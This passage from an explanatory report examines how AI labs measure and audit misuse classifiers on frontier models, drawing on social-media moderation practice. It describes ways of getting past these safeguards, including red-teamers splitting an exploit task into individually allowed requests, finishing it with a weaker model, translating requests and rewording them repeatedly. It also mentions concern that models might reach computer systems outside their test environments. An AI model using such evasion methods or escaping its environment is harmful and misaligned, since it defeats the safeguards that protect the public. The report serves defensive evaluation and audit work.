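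The episode also showed that the industry had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest level, whatever the other scores are. Companies can raise the level but not lower it.

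A scale like this helps a lab decide what to fix first, which a plain count of jailbreaks can't do. It also helps readers interpret a lab's assurances. Anthropic later said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the five levels, so the statement doesn't rule out a "high" severity jailbreak.

### The August biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced the biology update mentioned earlier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, created new training data and retrained the classifier. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about topics such as symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker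 model.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research with both good and bad uses, but it gives no recall figure. If the old classifier caught 990 of 1,000 harmful test requests and the new one caught 970, both would generally trigger, but the new one would miss three times as many.

The 85% reduction in fallbacks also doesn't show whether the new classifier still catches dangerous requests. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, 500 of them for dangerous requests. The new one would cause 1,500, which could include all 500 of the dangerous requests or none of them.

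The update quite plausibly did little harm to recall. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so many of the blocked queries must have been harmless ones that the classifier could learn to recognise. Unlike raising a threshold, retraining can reduce false positives and false negatives at the same time. But Anthropic could have shown the effect on recall by running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publishing both recall figures.

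### How Anthropic tested Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, gives more evidence about the cybersecurity classifiers. They work in two stages, like those in the January study. The card for Fable 5 described the traffic that the first-stage probe forwards as "suspicious", while the new card describes it as "cyber related". If this is more than a change of wording, Anthropic's first stage has become more like OpenAI's topic filter.

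Anthropic ran the classifiers on a set of harmful examples and reports that they "fully saturate" it, meaning that they reached the maximum recall. This is reassuring for the kinds of request in the set. But a saturated test can't show whether the next version is better, and the set may not contain the cases that the classifiers would miss.

Two further tests used real traffic. In one, Anthropic's monitoring probes picked out requests to find software flaws, and a language model graded them. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive requests than Fable 5 did, partly because a policy change allows users to look for flaws in source code, though not in compiled programs. As with Pinterest's relabelled reference set, the lower block rate doesn't by itself mean that the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

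The sample also excludes any unusual kind of request that the monitoring probes miss. A blocking classifier that misses the same kind of request will therefore look better in this test than it is.

For the other test, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions with two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to identify the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, whose safeguards are looser. Real sessions are much better evidence than invented prompts, but people who choose Fable may ask for different things than users of the older models did. Anthropic's description of the test also doesn't include how often the language model's labels match those of human experts. If the model wrongly labels some attacks as defensive, correct blocks will be counted as false positives.

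Anthropic also tested the model with the additional safeguards turned off to see how it behaves by itself, so the results don't measure the classifiers. The card reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests through the programming interface and 99.5% in Anthropic's own app.

### Attacks on Fable 5.1

Anthropic's internal attack test uses a language model without safeguards to simulate a human red-teamer. This attacker model gets up to 400 calls per task, is told when a request is blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. An automatic check confirms whether it has achieved the goal. Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded the grader. It then reran the older models, which made it possible to tell whether a different score came from the model or from the changed test. Fable 5.1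 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, also tried to break the safeguards, spending about 74 hours and sending over 6,500 requests. Each request was part of a task that required reproducing an attack on a publicly documented flaw. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and didn't get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed these and concluded that its policy allowed one. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into smaller requests that the policy also allowed. Four of the ten led to a working attack, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied essential parts.

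If someone had counted errors the usual way, by labelling each request separately, they would have found no classifier misses in these cases, because every request was acceptable by itself. A labeller who saw the whole project would have reached a different judgement. Anthropic doesn't consider these breaks serious because it expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help. The same method might matter more on a task that weaker models can't finish.

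Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to ask for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics. The attacker got useful information on two dual-use topics and no harmful ones. Zero successes in 100 is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3.6% on similar harmful topics. A third company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

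The table compares the evidence for the three safeguards.

| | Final version in the January study | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mainly cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity tests |
| Test data | About 7,000 stored attack exchanges, used to develop its parts | 410 attempts at an exploit test | Harmful examples and graded user sessions |
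| Threshold rule | 0.1% of WildChat in the component tests | Wide safety margin | Wide margin, with fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch |
| Evidence from traffic | 0.05% of queries flagged in shadow deployment | Fewer than 5% of sessions affected at launch | Fewer blocks on defensive work than Fable 5 |
| Red-teaming | 1,736 hours, one high-risk vulnerability | Over 1,000 bounty hours, no universal jailbreak | About 74 hours by Trajectory Labs, plus automated attacks |
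| Outside review | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and FAR.AI tested various versions | UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan |

The outside testers for Fable 5.1 worked under contract to Anthropic, as auditors do for the platforms they audit. The testers did report possible breaks, and Anthropic published them with its own view of how serious they were.

### Wrong blocks and how users can contest them

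When the classifier wrongly blocks a request, the request goes to a weaker model before the user can send feedback about the error. According to Anthropic's help page, the app stays on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger the classifier again. One false positive can therefore affect many later questions, and a per-query flag rate doesn't measure that effect.

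To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. The charge applies to biology, distillation and frontier AI development, the categories in which Anthropic says its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Anthropic evidently measures these rates by category, but it discloses only which are lowest, not the figures. The charge makes it more expensive for attackers to probe the classifiers, but users blocked by mistake also pay it.

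Anthropic's November announcement of the current versions, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), says that organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through two verification programmes for access to Mythos, the same model as Fable with looser restrictions. Verification solves a problem that no classifier can solve from the text alone, because a request to break into a network may be legitimate or criminal depending on who owns the network.

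If verification leads many security professionals to move to Mythos, Fable will get fewer legitimate requests that look dangerous, and its fallback rate will drop even if the classifiers stay the same. The rate will also drop if frustrated users stop asking about blocked subjects. Anthropic could separate these effects from improvements in the classifiers by running old and new versions on the same stored traffic. It keeps this traffic partly to find attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false positives.

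### Starting again with each new model

A probe works with only one AI model, so a lab has to train a new probe for each model it releases. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested whether a lab can predict how well the next probe will work. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using 32 to one million labelled examples. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmless item above a random harmful one.

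Testing the probes required six new datasets. On many public safety datasets, the probes came close to a perfect score after a few dozen examples, often because the wording alone revealed the label. Other public datasets ran out of examples while the probes were still improving. The new datasets consist of pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, a request about printing banknotes that could pass as real is paired with one about printing stage money.

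With a million examples, the error in telling true statements from false ones fell steadily as the models got larger. For one family of models, it was approximately

error = 0.15 × *N*^(−0.22)

where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters. Doubling the size cuts the error by about 14%. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed about 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its best result, while the largest, with 72 billion, needed about 240.

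Formulas fitted to smaller models predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. That is accurate enough to plan how many labels to collect, but much too rough to set a threshold. As the earlier test of outdated probes showed, false positives can jump while a ranking measure stays steady. Two probes with the same error can differ in how many attacks they catch when each is limited to escalating 5.5% of traffic. A lab still has to measure both false positives and attacks caught on the new model, using fresh attacks and its own users' requests.

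## Which platform practices would work for frontier-model safeguards

Platforms and AI labs both look for rare violations in huge amounts of harmless material, so labs could reuse some of the platforms' methods. But a single missed request for help with a weapon could do more harm than a million missed spam posts, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets past the safeguard.

### Arguments for and against borrowing

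Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* argues that AI safety can't start from scratch because there is no time to repeat the slow learning of the social media years, though it accepts that frontier models also raise new technical problems. The World Economic Forum (2024) said that AI teams may not know the established procedures for handling illegal content, and that machine learning engineers may have no experience writing policy.

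A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team is more doubtful in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*. Social media teams found that attackers could easily disguise the content of a post, so they came to rely on users' behaviour. A misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's content and rely instead on how quickly people reshared it. A conversation with an AI model usually has one user and no resharing, so most behavioural signals are missing, although labs can still compare accounts.

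This is a good reason to expect classification to be harder for labs than for platforms. It isn't a reason to reject the platforms' ways of measuring errors, because expert labels and random samples can test a classifier whatever signals it uses.

The essay also argues that labs should put most of their effort into training models to respond well, and that an output filter that catches a lot is a sign of a fault elsewhere. Forum AI sells evaluations of how models respond, so it has an interest in this view. The argument makes sense for medical or political questions, which usually have a good answer. It is less convincing for questions about nerve agents, where the lab wants the model to refuse and a jailbreak may defeat its training. Anthropic uses classifiers alongside safety training, access controls and later monitoring, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

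None of these writers tested a platform method on a lab's traffic, so each recommendation below is an inference from how the methods work on platforms, unless a source is named for it.

### What random review can rule out

Suppose a lab reviews *n* randomly chosen exchanges and finds no misuse. If the true rate of misuse is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*). That chance is 5% when *np* is about 3, so the lab can say with 95% confidence that

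*p* < 3 / *n*

| Exchanges reviewed, with no misuse found | Upper limit on the rate | Misuse that could remain per 100 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

To rule out a rate above one in 100 million, a lab would need about 300 million correctly labelled exchanges. Labelling them at one minute each would take 5 million hours, or about 2,500 people working for a year. Pinterest's automated system, which according to Dobi and colleagues processes over a million items a day, would take about 300 days to label that many.

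The labels also have to be right. If the labeller recognises only a share *r* of misuse, the limit becomes 3 / (*rn*), so a labeller that misses half of it would need 600 million exchanges for the same limit. If it can't recognise a new disguise, more labels won't reveal attacks that use it. False positives matter less here than for Pinterest's prevalence estimates. A labeller that wrongly marked one exchange in a million would produce 300 false alarms in 300 million exchanges, and experts could read all 300.

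Sampling risky items more heavily, as Pinterest does, would help somewhat. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the probe escalated and the second classifier then cleared about 5.45% of all traffic. If 90% of missed misuse were in that traffic, a reviewer would find it about 16 times as often there as in a random sample. But if an attacker fools the probe, their traffic ends up in the other 94.5%, which the lab would sample less heavily.

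The 3/*n* rule also describes only the period sampled. Once someone finds a working jailbreak and shares it, last month's rate no longer predicts this month's. A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. This matters more for frontier models than for spam filtering, because an attacker may need only one good answer, while a spammer gains very little from getting one post through.

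### Precision when misuse is very rare

In the earlier example, 10 million queries included ten real attempts, and precision was 0.2%. If there were only ten attempts in 100 million exchanges, a flag rate of 0.05% would produce 50,000 flags, and precision would be at most 0.02%.

By the rule used earlier to set thresholds, blocking all 50,000 is still better than allowing them all if a miss does more than about 5,000 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That ratio is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but not for most requests about computer security. So low precision alone doesn't justify switching off a safeguard.

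False positives are a good reason to limit what happens after a flag. Sending 50,000 requests to a weaker model would inconvenience users, but suspending the users who sent them would punish many innocent people. Like platforms, labs can set separate thresholds for separate actions, with a low one for rerouting and a much higher one, plus a human decision, for closing an account. Reviewing all 50,000 flags at five minutes each would take about 4,200 hours, much of it from people with rare expertise.

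### Policies and reference sets

Labs should adopt versioned policies and expert reference sets. They already write policies for their classifiers, and the correct labels change at least as fast as on a platform. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been severe. Today it would get the lowest severity rating because every scanner detects the flaw. Each label in a lab's reference set therefore needs a date and a policy version, and experts need to relabel the set when other models gain the same capabilities.

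Pinterest's policy experts write the rules, so they can settle what a rule means. A virologist can judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker, but not whether the AI lab meant to block it. A lab needs both policy experts and subject experts, and should measure how often they agree. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from Social Media's Tribulations* notes that social media companies came to rely on outside experts for policy advice, and warns against consulting them only for appearances.

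A good reference set for biological weapons would contain dangerous questions and answers. If it leaked, it could help people who want to make such weapons. Labs could reduce the danger by leaving out full answers when the request alone is enough to label it, and by giving access only to a few vetted people. This would make the labels harder for outsiders to check, but I think a small, secret set with expert labels is still better than a large one labelled only by a language model.

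### Random review of unflagged traffic

Labs should also review random samples of exchanges, mainly to find common failures. If one in 10,000 exchanges used a popular jailbreak, a sample of 30,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling should work better for cybercrime than for biological weapons, because phishing and malware are probably far more common. Even if a sample of 30,000 contained no help with a weapon, someone could still have received it.

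Privacy is a serious obstacle to random review. People tell AI models about their health, their legal problems and their employers' secrets, and random review means reading conversations that gave no cause for suspicion. Dobi and colleagues give Pinterest's labeller content without user identities, restrict who can see the samples, and limit how long Pinterest keeps them. A lab could do the same, but removing the account name doesn't help much if the conversation itself identifies the user, as a pasted CV would.

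A language model could screen the sample first and pass only suspicious exchanges to human reviewers. This would protect most users' privacy, but reviewers would still have to read some of the exchanges the model didn't flag to find out what it missed. If a lab's terms prevent review for some customers, its estimate covers only the rest, and attackers may prefer the accounts that nobody reviews. The lab should therefore publish the share of its traffic that was eligible for sampling.

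Sampling single exchanges is also the wrong way to detect an attack split into harmless-looking parts, as in the ten cases that Trajectory Labs reported. If an attacker splits a project into 20 requests and the lab samples one exchange in 1,000, the chance that the sample includes two or more of them is only about 0.02%. Sampling accounts and reading each one's recent history would work better, but it would intrude more on the users selected, and an attacker could defeat it by spreading the work over several accounts.

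Anthropic's researchers cut the stored attacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to 20,000 tokens (word fragments), so testing on them provides little evidence about attacks that unfold over a very long conversation.

### Separate measurement from enforcement

If a lab uses its blocking classifier to label the sample, it will find no misses. Using a similar model is only a little better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a probe that the researchers trained on labels from another of their classifiers. The probe's scores were still less correlated with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. This suggests that a labeller with a different design can catch some of the blocking classifier's mistakes, and that one with different training data as well would be better still.

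Labs can also copy Pinterest's launch rule. Dobi and colleagues don't release a prevalence metric until the language model's results are close enough to the majority decision of three people. Labs should compare the model's results with those of experts and include disguised attacks in the comparison.

Pinterest takes no action on what its measuring system finds. A lab can't follow that rule if a sampled conversation shows someone planning an attack. But it can record the label before passing the case to its enforcement team, so that enforcement doesn't change the estimate for that sample.

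### Written reasons for thresholds

Platforms are a poor model for documenting thresholds, since the public learned of Meta's 2023 thresholds from a newspaper. Labs should record why they chose each threshold, what false positives and successful attacks they expected, and who approved it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI labs, says some developers have begun to explore structured documentation inspired by safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

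A lab that sets a threshold is already guessing how much worse a missed weapons request is than a wrongful refusal. Nobody knows the true ratio, so writing down the reasons for the threshold could make the guess look more precise than it is. But if the lab writes down 5,000 to 1, a biosecurity expert can argue that the ratio should be 500 or 500,000 to 1. Publishing the exact threshold might help attackers, so the lab could give it to its auditors and publish only the reasoning.

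### Shadow tests

Anthropic has already used a shadow deployment to measure how often a new classifier would refuse requests. A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the classifier would block the right requests. Platforms address this by labelling the cases on which the old and new versions disagree, and labs should do the same.

In the earlier example, an update cuts fallbacks from 10,000 to 1,500. If the new classifier adds no new blocks, it allows 8,500 requests that the old one blocked. If experts read a random 3,000 of these and find none dangerous, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the dangerous share, or eight or nine requests. The bound is useful because the experts are sampling a small group of suspicious requests instead of all traffic. The sample doesn't include attacks that both versions miss.

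A shadow test can't show how attackers will respond either, so labs should red-team the new version before it replaces the old one.

### Drift checks on fixed and fresh sets

Pinterest's two drift checks should also work for frontier-model safeguards, with one change. A lab can run the fixed-set check after every update, but the fresh set for the other check has to contain new attacks, because the lab's developers will have trained on the old ones.

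A safeguard may score lower on new attacks because it has become weaker or because the red-teamers have become better. A lab could tell which by running the same attacks on the previous version, if that version is still available. Anthropic did something similar when it reran older models after changing its internal attack test.

Pinterest's alarms respond to changes in a weekly average, which would be far too slow for a lab that discovered a universal jailbreak. For the most dangerous subjects, one confirmed jailbreak should be enough to start an investigation.

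### Reporting habits to avoid

Labs should avoid presenting accuracy, or precision labeled as accuracy, as evidence that a safeguard works. As in the earlier platform example, a classifier that never blocked anything would have near-perfect accuracy. Precision is more informative but doesn't show how much misuse the classifier misses. Davy links recall to users' safety and precision to their freedom of expression, so a lab that publishes only one leaves out half of the trade-off.

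Appeals already understate mistakes on platforms, and they are an even worse measure for labs. A biologist who gets a worse answer may rephrase the question or switch to another company's model without complaining. Attackers won't report that the model helped them. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports on Pinterest. Complaints are still a good way to find harmless requests that a classifier wrongly flags.

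Results are hard to compare when companies choose their own definitions. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, gives the example of Facebook's duty to suspend people who "frequently" post illegal content. Facebook defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour block. Similarly, a lab can lower its false positive rate by classifying blocks in the safety margin as intentional.

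Labs have to choose their own definitions while no common standard exists, but fixing them too early has drawbacks. Davy criticises the DSA for writing its metrics into law, where they are hard to change when problems emerge. A sensible compromise would be for labs to publish their definitions and, whenever they change one, report both the old and new measures for a while.

Finally, an average refusal rate can hide serious problems for small groups of users. If biologists send 0.1% of all queries and the classifier wrongly refuses 20% of those, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points, but the model would be nearly useless for many biologists.

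An average can also hide poor recall in one language, as with Roblox's voice classifier. On a platform, this mainly harms the people who use that language. But an attacker can translate a request into whichever language works best, so for a lab the worst result matters more than the average. Labs should report both, with confidence intervals, because the worst of many results may be partly due to chance in a small sample.

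### Combining red-teaming with sampling

Red-teaming can reveal attacks that no real user has tried yet. The testers know what they are attempting, so they can recognise a success even if every request looks innocent, and they can follow an attack across several sessions. But red-teaming can't show how often real users attempt misuse or how many harmless users the classifier blocks, and the testers may not think of some simple kinds of misuse. Random samples of real traffic can fill these gaps, as long as the misuse is common enough to appear in them.

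A lab could use red-teaming to estimate how much misuse its labellers miss. Suppose it secretly adds 100 successful attacks to the exchanges they review, and they recognise 60. If they find no real misuse in 30,000 random exchanges, the upper limit on the misuse rate is about 3 / (0.6 × 30,000), or one in 6,000, instead of the one in 10,000 it would be if they recognised all misuse. Real attackers may disguise their requests better than the red-teamers did, so this limit could still be too low.

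### Outside auditors for AI labs

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The commitment puts into practice an accord the six companies signed with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent board members.

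The controls are supposed to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, so an auditor could reasonably examine misuse classifiers. But the White House stressed in its statement on the deadlines that models must not access computer systems in unexpected ways. Auditors might therefore spend most of their time checking whether models stay inside their test environments.

The accord creates no legal duties. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after they hire the auditors, to put minimum internal standards in place. An auditor could use that month to argue for stricter standards, or wait and check the company against whatever standards it sets.

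Platform audits show how the second approach can go wrong. Holznagel found that EY, in its first DSA audit of Facebook, tested the platform against the wording of the law and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. EY had agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation. DSA Observatory found that the first audits of platforms' risk management mostly checked procedures, which left platforms largely free to set the standards they were judged by.

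In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors of AI labs should be able to define their own metrics and criteria. For a misuse classifier, this would mean the auditor decides what counts as a successful attack and which harmless users to include in the false positive test. The lab could correct factual mistakes but not choose the test.

Auditors would also have to test the classifiers themselves. EY's audit of YouTube gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms, and Holznagel found similar wording in audits by KPMG and Deloitte. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) found that DSA auditors differed widely in how deeply they examined AI systems. If an audit of a misuse classifier excluded algorithms as EY's did, it would have almost no value, because the classifier is an algorithm.

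A useful first audit could be fairly small. The auditor could have independent experts relabel a random sample of the lab's reference set, compare the old and new classifiers on requests they classify differently, and attack the live system from ordinary accounts without telling the lab when. Holznagel wanted DSA auditors to do more hands-on testing like this. For one requirement, EY described inspecting a single notice submitted to Facebook to see whether a confirmation arrived.

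Auditors will find it difficult to be independent because the companies choose them, as platforms do under the DSA, which is why AlgorithmWatch calls such audits "second-party". Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. The firms that know these safeguards best include those that labs already pay to attack them, and a firm shouldn't audit a safeguard it helped to improve.

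The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. This is true of daily testing, since an auditor can't watch every release, but it is a poor reason to let a lab decide whether its own tests were good enough.

Audit results will also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and also changed the classifiers between releases. A yearly audit like the DSA's could easily describe a safeguard that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions are no longer true. For a misuse classifier, a new underlying model, a retrained classifier or a changed threshold should each trigger at least a partial retest.
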